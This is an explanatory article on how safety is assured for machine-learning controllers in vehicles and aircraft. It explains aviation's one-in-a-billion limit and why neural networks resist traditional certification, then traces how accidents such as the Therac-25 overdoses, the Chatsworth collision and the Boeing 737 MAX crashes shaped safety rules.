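# Safety guarantees for AI-controlled vehicles and aircraft, and the accidents that led to demands for them

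## What a safety guarantee is, and why learned controllers are hard to guarantee

A safety guarantee for a car or an aircraft is a justified claim that the machine will keep the risk of harm acceptably low in the conditions its makers designed it for. Engineers call the work behind such a claim assurance. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines assurance as giving people justified confidence that they can rely on a product. For most of the history of cars and aircraft, this work dealt with hardware and with rules that people had written. With machine learning, engineers choose a mathematical structure, usually a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The result is a rule that no person wrote and that people usually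 can't read.

### The control loop and where learning enters it

Take a car keeping to its lane on a motorway. A camera records the road, a computer works out how far the car sits from the middle of the lane and picks a steering angle, and a motor turns the wheels. The car moves, the next image differs, and the cycle repeats many times a second. This is a control loop: sense, decide, act. The rule that turns a measured error into an action is the control law, and a hand-written one can be as short as

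$$\text{steering angle} = -k \times \text{distance from lane centre}$$

where the designer picks the number $k$. The further the car drifts to the right, the harder it steers left. (A usable law also takes in the car's heading, or the car would weave.) Each action changes the next measurement, so a small error can fade over the following cycles or grow, and a controller that looks accurate on single images may still drive badly.

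Learning can enter this loop in perception, where a network finds the lane in the image; in planning, where it chooses a path; or in the control law itself. Aircraft can use learning in the same places. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists networks for spotting debris on runways, for predicting trajectories, and for making the fast inner corrections of flight control. A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that chooses control actions and whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A perception network doesn't choose actions, but it needs assurance too, because a correct control law will still steer into the ditch if it receives the wrong lane position. General-purpose language models now also control robots in tests, although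 they were not built for it.

The safety argument for a car depends heavily on what the human is expected to do. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all of the driving within stated conditions, and nobody has to watch the road. The safety argument for driver assistance relies on the driver to catch the system's mistakes, which is a lot to expect. A column in Communications of the ACM on what car makers could learn from aviation points out that pilots repeatedly rehearse emergencies in simulators, while a driving licence requires no such training. It adds that because emergencies are rare, it is nearly impossible to keep a driver ready to take over within a fraction of a second.

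The stated conditions are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds or airspace in which a system is designed to work. For a learned component, the domain also determines what the developers' data must cover. Agogino and colleagues note that performance typically drops when the inputs in service follow a different pattern from the training data, for instance because the weather or the time of day has changed.

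### What kinds of guarantee exist

Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements are right for the real world. For example, a lane-keeping system might pass every test for staying within 30 centimetres of the lane centre, but that requirement could still be wrong when a lorry hangs over the line. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the product meets the safety rules.

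Formal verification, the most demanding kind of evidence, is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a property for every input in a stated set, not just for a sample of them. The proof covers only the model, so it may not hold for the real car if its tyres or sensors behave differently. Verification also becomes impractical for large neural networks. Verifying a network's properties is NP-complete, which means roughly that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons.

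A statistical bound limits how often a system fails, rather than guaranteeing its behavior on every input. Engineers test a sample of inputs and infer, with a stated confidence, an upper limit on the failure rate. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) works through the example of a network that finds runways in camera images, with a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Engineers can derive such a bound without understanding how the network works, but it holds only to the extent that the sample resembles the conditions the system meets in service. Agogino and colleagues state that nobody can sample a potentially infinite input space completely, so developers can establish how well a network handles new inputs only by measurement. Developers compare the network's errors on its training data with its errors on test data they held back,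 which has to represent real-world inputs.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine proofs, test results and engineering judgement, and its quality depends on the people who write and challenge it. Run-time assurance removes the need to trust the learned part. A trusted monitor watches the less trusted controller in operation and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit. The monitor must be simple enough to assure by ordinary means, and there must be a safe fallback. This is easier to provide for cars, which can usually perform a manoeuvre such as pulling over, than for airliners, whose flight controls have to work until landing.

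A review of certification methods for machine learning concluded that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality (cited in Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026).

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Safety requirements for conventional aircraft systems depend on how much harm a failure could do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts failures into five grades of severity and sets an acceptable probability for each. The table lists the grades and probabilities from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), with the matching software level in the last column.

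| Severity | Typical effect | Accepted average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
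| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems combined. Checking every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA reached the same number when it considered fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, the agency first proposed that such a system should be like the wings and never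 fail. Engineers cannot design to that requirement, and in May 1974 the FAA specified 10⁻⁹ per hour in a one-page memo to NASA.

The 10⁻⁹ limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure comes from a division using two round-number guesses. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but the agency also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. It does not accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

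The one-in-a-billion figure also works only for parts that break at a rate someone can estimate. A software design mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure when particular circumstances trigger it. Exhaustive testing can find such mistakes in simple systems, but the FAA calls it impossible or impractical for complex ones because they have too many states to try. No feasible amount of test flying could directly demonstrate one-in-a-billion reliability either. The agency therefore accepts evidence of rigorous development instead, and requires more rigour where a failure could do more harm. The required rigour is expressed as a design assurance level, from A (strictest) to E. Level A describes how thoroughly developers specified, built and checked the software, rather than a measured failure rate.

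### Why the method breaks on a neural network

For software, rigour mostly means tracing. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers link each requirement to more detailed requirements, those to source code, and all of them to tests, with links that run in both directions. Suppose the software is required to warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up, and a line of code checks the altitude and the gear. If that line were missing, the requirement would have no code linked to it. If another line silenced the warning whenever the flaps were out, a reviewer would find no requirement linked to it and question why it was included.

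Developers also check this by measuring coverage. They run the tests they wrote from the requirements and look for code that the tests never exercised. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning needs three tests: low with gear up (warning), low with gear down (silence), and high with gear up (silence). The extra flap condition would show up as untested.

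A neural network contains almost nothing that these tools can analyse. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The code for this arithmetic is short and much the same whether the network reads runway signs or recognises cats, because the weights determine what the network does.

The first difficulty is writing the requirements. Engineers turned to learning because they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training and not from "shall" statements. The training examples become the specification, and a gap in them is a missing requirement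 that no reviewer will find by reading. Agogino and colleagues add that the usual measures of a network's performance, such as its average error, do not readily relate to safety objectives. Average error does not show whether the errors occur on an empty taxiway or in the last seconds before touchdown.

Neural networks also cannot meet the standard's tracing objectives, according to Dmitriev and colleagues' 2022 analysis, because it is practically impossible to map the values of automatically tuned weights to particular functions. Retraining a network raises the problem again, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* observes. A training run may change every weight at once, whereas a programmer who edits one line of code can say which requirement it affects.

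Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests run, is a poor check on neural networks because a few tests can reach all of the code. In the experiments of *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs ran every line of code for all fifteen networks under test. Aviation's strictest coverage measure also works poorly. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) points out that when neurons use a smooth function, the code has no branches and one test case satisfies the measure. When each neuron contains an if-then-else, the possible combinations of branches grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the same paper calls the measure intractable. A network of 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰.

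A single test can run all of a neural network's code, so researchers have tried counting the neurons that tests exercise instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues object that every input exercises all neurons to some degree, so a single test again gives 100%. But the result depends on what counts as exercised. The DeepXplore experiments counted a neuron only if its scaled output rose above 0.75, and by that rule the ten inputs that had covered all the code covered between 2.5% and 3.9% of the neurons in three driving networks. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) evaluate six such measures in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, partly on a network for taxiing aircraft.

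Even if a coverage measure can tell tests apart, it is of little use unless a higher score means a safer network, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tested nine image-classification models. It found no significant difference in quality between models retrained on test cases that raised coverage and models retrained on test cases that did not. Searches that followed the network's gradients towards an error also found more defects than searches guided by coverage. The paper did not test controllers, but nothing in its results suggests that coverage would work better for them.

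### How far the old rules stretch

Learned components can still meet existing rules if little depends on them. Dmitriev and colleagues' 2022 route to level D treats the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. Level D sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so the tracing problem remains but does not prevent compliance. Collins Aerospace took a similar approach with a real product, a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It rates level D because the pilot always decides, and the FAA agreed with the company on a way to show compliance.

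Level C has stricter requirements, which *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Bostanov, 2023) meets with two redundant networks of dissimilar design, so that a mistake by one need not affect the aircraft. This works only if the two don't make the same mistake, and networks trained on similar photographs may well fail on the same images. The more severe the possible consequences, the more this matters, because the FAA treats multiple failures as one unless applicants can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

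Christensen and colleagues report that standard verification and validation methods are insufficient above level C. Europe's aviation regulator has responded by extending assurance to the learning process. Learned controllers are still hard to assure at levels A and B, where they could cause deaths.

### Approval before use, and self-certification

An aircraft maker faces these difficulties before it sells anything, because it must show that its design complies with the rules, and the aircraft cannot enter service until the FAA finds that it does. American car makers, by contrast, certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards but issues no approvals. It has run compliance tests since 1968, and the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains that federal law allows it to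 order or encourage a recall when a product violates its standards. NHTSA (2020) has confirmed that makers need not design a vehicle so that the official test procedures can be run on it.

Learned controllers are kept out of an airliner's critical systems because there is no accepted way to trace a network's behaviour. That alone does not keep the same kind of network out of an American car, and a weakness the maker missed may be discovered on public roads. Recalls then fix only some of the affected cars. NHTSA researchers put the combined annual completion rate at 67% for recalls between 2010 and 2014.

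Cars also lack an equivalent of the one-in-a-billion target. The main industry standard for electronic failures in cars, ISO 26262, ranks components by criticality but avoids numerical limits on deaths, according to the column in Communications of the ACM. Using 2018 figures and an assumed average speed of 40 miles per hour, the column estimates about 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour for human drivers in the United States. That is 500 times the aviation figure, but the comparison is loose because the estimate for drivers covers all road deaths, while the aviation figure is a limit for a single failure condition. Based on the same figures, automated cars a hundred times safer than the average driver would still kill 365 people a year in the United States.

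## How accidents produced safety rules before machine learning

The American practice of approving aircraft before they enter service developed over several decades. Some of its rules fit the aviation saying that they are "written in blood". An accident happened, investigators worked out why, somebody demanded a change, and a rule followed. In other cases, people had demanded the change before the accident, or no particular accident prompted the rule.

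### American aviation, 1926 to 1958

For two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, the United States did not require pilots to be licensed or aircraft to be inspected. In 1923 alone, barnstormers, the stunt pilots who toured county fairs, had 179 accidents that killed 85 people, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. The barnstormers resisted federal licensing. Aircraft manufacturers wanted it because crashes hurt sales, since few people would buy tickets while they associated flying with death. At the manufacturers' urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, which made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, enforcing traffic rules and promoting the industry. In the 1930s the rate of fatal accidents fell from about 100 to about 10 per 100 million miles flown, but aircraft and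 navigation were also improving, so not all of the decline was due to the law.

Two crashes then brought the department's own record into question. In 1931 an airliner crash killed everyone on board, including Knute Rockne, the University of Notre Dame's football coach, and public grief forced the department to release its accident reports for the first time. In 1935 another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico, and the investigation turned into a political fight. The department ran the navigation aids that pilots relied on, so it would have had to blame itself if they failed. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved aviation safety to an independent authority, with an Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. According to the FAA's history of the period, the Act also let the authority regulate airline fares and routes, which neither crash explains. The separate safety board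 lasted only until 1940, when President Roosevelt split up the authority and investigations went to a board that also wrote safety rules and regulated the airlines' business.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual flight rules, so they were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Air traffic had more than doubled since the end of the Second World War, and the government had done little about the risk of mid-air collisions. After a public outcry, the government put $250 million into modernising air traffic control, according to MMAC, the FAA's aeronautical centre in Oklahoma City.

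Creating a new agency took longer. FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* recounts two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between civil and military aircraft. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill on 21 May, and President Eisenhower asked Congress on 13 June to act quickly. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision but only three months after Monroney introduced his bill. FAA's *A Historical Perspective* attributes the Act to both the collisions and the approaching introduction of jet airliners. Faster aircraft leave pilots less time to see each other, so jets would probably have forced some reform even without the Grand Canyon collision.

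### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it increased the beam current about 100 times and aimed the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the machine was in an unsafe state. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to do much of their work.

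*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six radiation overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987 among a total of eleven machines. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a normal treatment. When he asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fail to spread its beam, engineers told him it could not.

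After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, but they changed the switch arrangement and claimed that the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn a few months later, staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim.

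The cause was discovered in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, pressed return through the remaining fields and switched on the beam. Two parts of the program, running at the same time, used what she had typed. The part that moved the turntable picked up the correction, but the other had already loaded the X-ray settings and begun adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but a routine cleared the signal that kept it checking, so it stopped after the first magnet. If the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, the turntable went to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two concurrent activities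 finishes first.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain, and indicated a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had already felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. He died five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same malfunction occurred during another man's treatment, and that man died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them this.

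In January 1987, after that mistake had been corrected, a different error caused the machine to give a second patient at Yakima perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The program used a one-byte variable to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and added one to it on every pass. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

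The Therac-20 allows something close to a controlled comparison, because it had the same editing error that caused the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it and making unusual corrections. These independent circuits kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt. AECL's 1983 safety analysis missed the importance of this protection. It left out programming errors, yet gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justification. By contrast, the FAA's method described earlier does not assign a failure rate to software.

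Before the Tyler deaths, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent check on the turntable in September 1985, and Canada's radiation bureau had requested one that November. AECL did not install it. After the overdoses in Tyler, AECL first wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger. The agency also declared the machine defective and demanded a plan of correction, which AECL revised five times. After the last overdose, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The final changes included a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

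The path from accident to remedy is well documented for the Therac-25, but the effect on medical software in general is harder to trace. American hospitals had no duty to report device accidents, and the government's audit office found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals. A 1990 law required hospitals to report. It also let the FDA regulate how manufacturers design devices, a power the agency used in *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP); Final Rule* (1996). The rule's background section justifies it with recall statistics, attributing to faulty design about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989, and over 90% of software-related failures in a slightly longer period. The section doesn't mention the Therac-25, whose recalls fell within those years but would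 have been a few entries among many.

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up a group on computers in radiation therapy in 1979, before the Therac-25 accidents, and Leveson and Turner write that the accidents intensified its work. The FDA never released a comprehensive framework for software, according to Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021). In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson judges the agency's follow-through weak and reports that similar overdoses continued. She prefers the submarine safety programme that the US Navy created after losing the *Thresher* in 1963, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered.

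### Chatsworth and automatic train control

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The commuter train's engineer had been texting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but can only recommend changes, found that the lack of positive train control on the line also contributed to the collision. Positive train control automatically brakes a train before it passes a stop signal or takes a curve too fast.

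President Bush signed a law requiring the system on 16 October, 34 days after the collision. The NTSB did not adopt its report until January 2010, so Congress must have based the content of the law on something other than the investigation's findings.

Congress first asked for a study of automatic train control in 1906, and federal regulators ordered simpler versions on some lines in 1922 and on the fastest trains in 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the NTSB recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration study whether to require such systems, and it repeated the recommendation in various forms for decades. The agency objected to the cost, and its 2004 analysis found that the costs outweighed the direct safety benefits. In 2005 a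 freight train ran through a wrongly set switch in South Carolina and released chlorine gas that killed nine people. That crash helped prompt the bills that Congress was considering when the trains collided at Chatsworth.

Those bills were well advanced. The House had passed its version in October 2007, and the Senate had passed another by unanimous consent on 1 August 2008, six weeks before the collision. Both included a deadline for train control (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The two chambers still had to agree on a text, and the House approved an amended version twelve days after the crash. A former chairman of the NTSB told *Trains* that it took a "tombstone mentality" to move Congress. The speed of those last weeks supports him, but the collision cannot explain the earlier votes.

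### Why some accidents change rules

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland analyses what he calls focusing events: sudden, fairly rare events that visibly harm a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn about at the same time. They help people who already want a change to be heard. Chatsworth fits the description closely. The theory also explains why some deaths attract little attention. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died on American railways, of whom 58% were trespassers, 37% were people at level crossings and 1% were passengers. Positive train control as Congress required it prevents none of the trespassing or crossing deaths. Road deaths are even more scattered. They averaged more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s, and by then individual ones had stopped being news, as *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in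 Issues in Science and Technology, points out.

A disaster can also change what a law contains. The standard example is the US drug law of 1938, which Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examine in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). Reformers had been trying to replace the old law since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The new law passed the following June. Its most important provision, which the reformers' earlier bills had lacked, required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

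John Downer's *Rational Accidents* is about how engineers know that a machine is reliable, and it gives crashes a larger role than either of these accounts does. Downer argues that no amount of testing could establish airliners' reliability, because tests depend on assumptions about what matters and some of those assumptions will be wrong. Manufacturers know their aircraft are reliable because they change designs slowly, fly them for an enormous number of hours, and study every crash for mistakes that the tests missed. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took two years to find the wreckage. Investigators learned that ice had disabled the speed sensors and that the pilots had then held the aircraft in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors across two aircraft families, and airline pilots around the world had to train for stalls at high altitude. An article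 in *Issues in Science and Technology* proposes giving American road regulators a similar power to make every robotaxi operator fix a hazard that one of them discovers.

If Downer is right, there is almost no reason to trust a new kind of controller at first, however well it tests, and retraining a network may undo some of the trust it has earned. The Therac-25 complicates this argument because its software also had a long record. AECL had reused routines from earlier machines that had treated patients for years, and the record was good because hardware in those machines had been catching the errors. Experience with a stable design is evidence of safety only while everything around the design stays the same, and engineers can easily remove a safeguard without knowing how often it has been needed.

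### Accidents that changed nothing

All these stories start with a rule and trace it back to a cause, and there is nearly always an earlier accident to find. A fair test would list every serious accident and every new safety rule in an industry before looking for connections, including accidents that led to no new rule and rules that no accident preceded.

The histories of aviation, medical devices and railways above do not contain such a count. Birkland's work provides part of it by starting from disasters and measuring how much attention Congress and the press gave them afterwards, but that attention may not lead to a rule. Kennedy, writing for History.com, gives a partial figure for mid-air collisions, citing an FAA report that recorded 410 involving civil aircraft in the United States between 1938 and 1960. Of these, 32 involved passenger airliners, and 22 of those were fatal. Histories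 of the 1958 Act usually mention one collision, and sometimes three.

The NTSB's railway figures look more complete. By January 2021 the board had investigated 154 accidents that positive train control would have prevented, starting with Darien, and the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* puts the deaths at 305. These accidents led to one federal mandate. But this list also starts from a proposal that succeeded, and nobody keeps a count of the accidents that an abandoned one would have prevented.

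Safety rules that came before accidents are easier to overlook. The Air Commerce Act is one, at least in the sense that no single crash prompted it. The one-in-a-billion limit is a better example because it was set before Concorde had carried a paying passenger, and past crashes influenced it only through their overall rate.

Dated documents are the first place to look for evidence of whether an accident created a demand for a safety rule or gave an old demand political force. If recommendations or bills from before the accident already contain the rule, the accident did not create the demand. By that test, the Chatsworth accident strengthened an old demand. The Therac-25 accidents created a demand and then strengthened it. The overdose at Hamilton led to the call for an independent check on the turntable, and AECL agreed to install it only after four more patients had been hurt.

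Documents can't show whether the old demand would have become law without an accident. For Chatsworth, a researcher could collect other bills that both chambers had passed in different versions by the summer of an election year and count how many became law without a disaster. If most did, the collision brought the requirement forward by a few months at most. If few did, it was probably decisive. The comparison should also include accidents that happened when political pressure was against the same demand, such as the one in Philadelphia in May 2015, when an Amtrak train took a curve at more than twice the speed limit and eight passengers died. The NTSB found that positive train control would have prevented the crash. Railroads were then struggling to install it by the end of that year, at an estimated cost of $14 billion, and in October Congress gave them three more years, with up to two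 beyond that for railroads that qualified. They met the last deadline in December 2020 (NTSB, 2021), 51 years after Darien.

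## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the certification of automatic flight control

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. MCAS followed rules that people had written and that fit in a paragraph. It contained no machine learning and had none of the features that make a neural network hard to certify. The FAA certified the aircraft with MCAS on board, and the software did largely what its designers had specified.

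### How MCAS worked

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found early in the design that the new engines and their casings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. If this angle, between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which counteracted the tendency by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also tilt the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its course without constant force on the control column.

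MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

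The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. With a working sensor, MCAS formed a control loop like the lane-keeping car's. It lowered the nose, and when the angle of attack fell, it stopped. A sensor stuck at a high value broke the loop because the reading no longer changed with the aircraft's movement. MCAS would then repeat its command until the pilots extended the flaps, engaged the autopilot or cut power to the trim motor. If the pilots did not fully reverse a command, the next one added to the remaining nose-down trim.

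Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to produce the same force. Boeing therefore raised the limit on stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

### Three flights with a false reading

The first crash began with a faulty replacement sensor. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, and Lion Air's maintenance staff probably did not test it when they installed it, according to Malaysiakini's account of the Indonesian investigation.

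On the aircraft's last flight before the accident, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to landing. His airspeed and altitude readings were also lower than the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began trimming the nose down. After this had happened several times, the crew noticed it, and the captain turned off the trim motor with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light.

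On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as Lion Air flight 610. The sensors disagreed by the same amount. MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps, it acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every command but did not fully reverse the last few. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst.

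Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. It described the signs of the fault and required pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, setting the cutout switches and leaving them set for the rest of the flight. The MAX stayed in service, with pilots expected to counter the known fault if it recurred.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa at 05:38 UTC on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one, and the captain's stick shaker started. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this. When MCAS acted again, he reversed all of the second command, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them to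 turn off the trim motor, as the FAA's directive instructed. This left the stabiliser where it was, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots, which suggests that they had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again and the nose went down. All 157 people on board died.

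Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the second crash. Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The French investigation agency, the BEA, includes inappropriate crew actions in the one-line summary on its accident page. The NTSB objected that the Ethiopian report left out evidence that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. It also called a finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. The criticisms of the crew may be fair, but they do little to defend the design, because its safety depended on crews responding correctly.

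### The safety assessment

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", the middle of the FAA's five grades, for the normal range of flight. This rating influenced the design by allowing MCAS to rely on one sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled that out, because the FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

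The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing had pilots fly an engineering simulator while the stabiliser moved as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the column, trim away the force immediately and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

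The simulation left out the false angle-of-attack reading that caused the tail to move. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker and produces airspeed and altitude alerts, so real crews were already dealing with alarms for other problems when the tail began to move. The NTSB found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how these alarms together would affect pilots. On all three flights, the crews responded differently from what Boeing had assumed.

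A rough calculation shows how much the assumption had to carry. Suppose false readings occurred at the highest rate acceptable for a major hazard, and that a crew's failure to respond correctly would cause a crash. To keep such crashes within the limit for catastrophic failures, the share $p$ of crews who failed would have to satisfy

$$10^{-5} \times p \leq 10^{-9}, \quad \text{so} \quad p \leq 10^{-4}$$

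or one crew in 10,000. In service, two of the three crews lost the aircraft. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but they are hard to reconcile with one in 10,000.

After Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise how MCAS worked at low speed, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept its hazard rating. Neither this evaluation nor the first simulated a faulty sensor. The NTSB's description also mentions only a single trim input, whereas Lion Air's crew faced more than 20. The FAA's (2022) review explaining the aircraft's return to service lists the repeated commands as a separate safety issue, alongside the single sensor and the amount of trim MCAS could apply.

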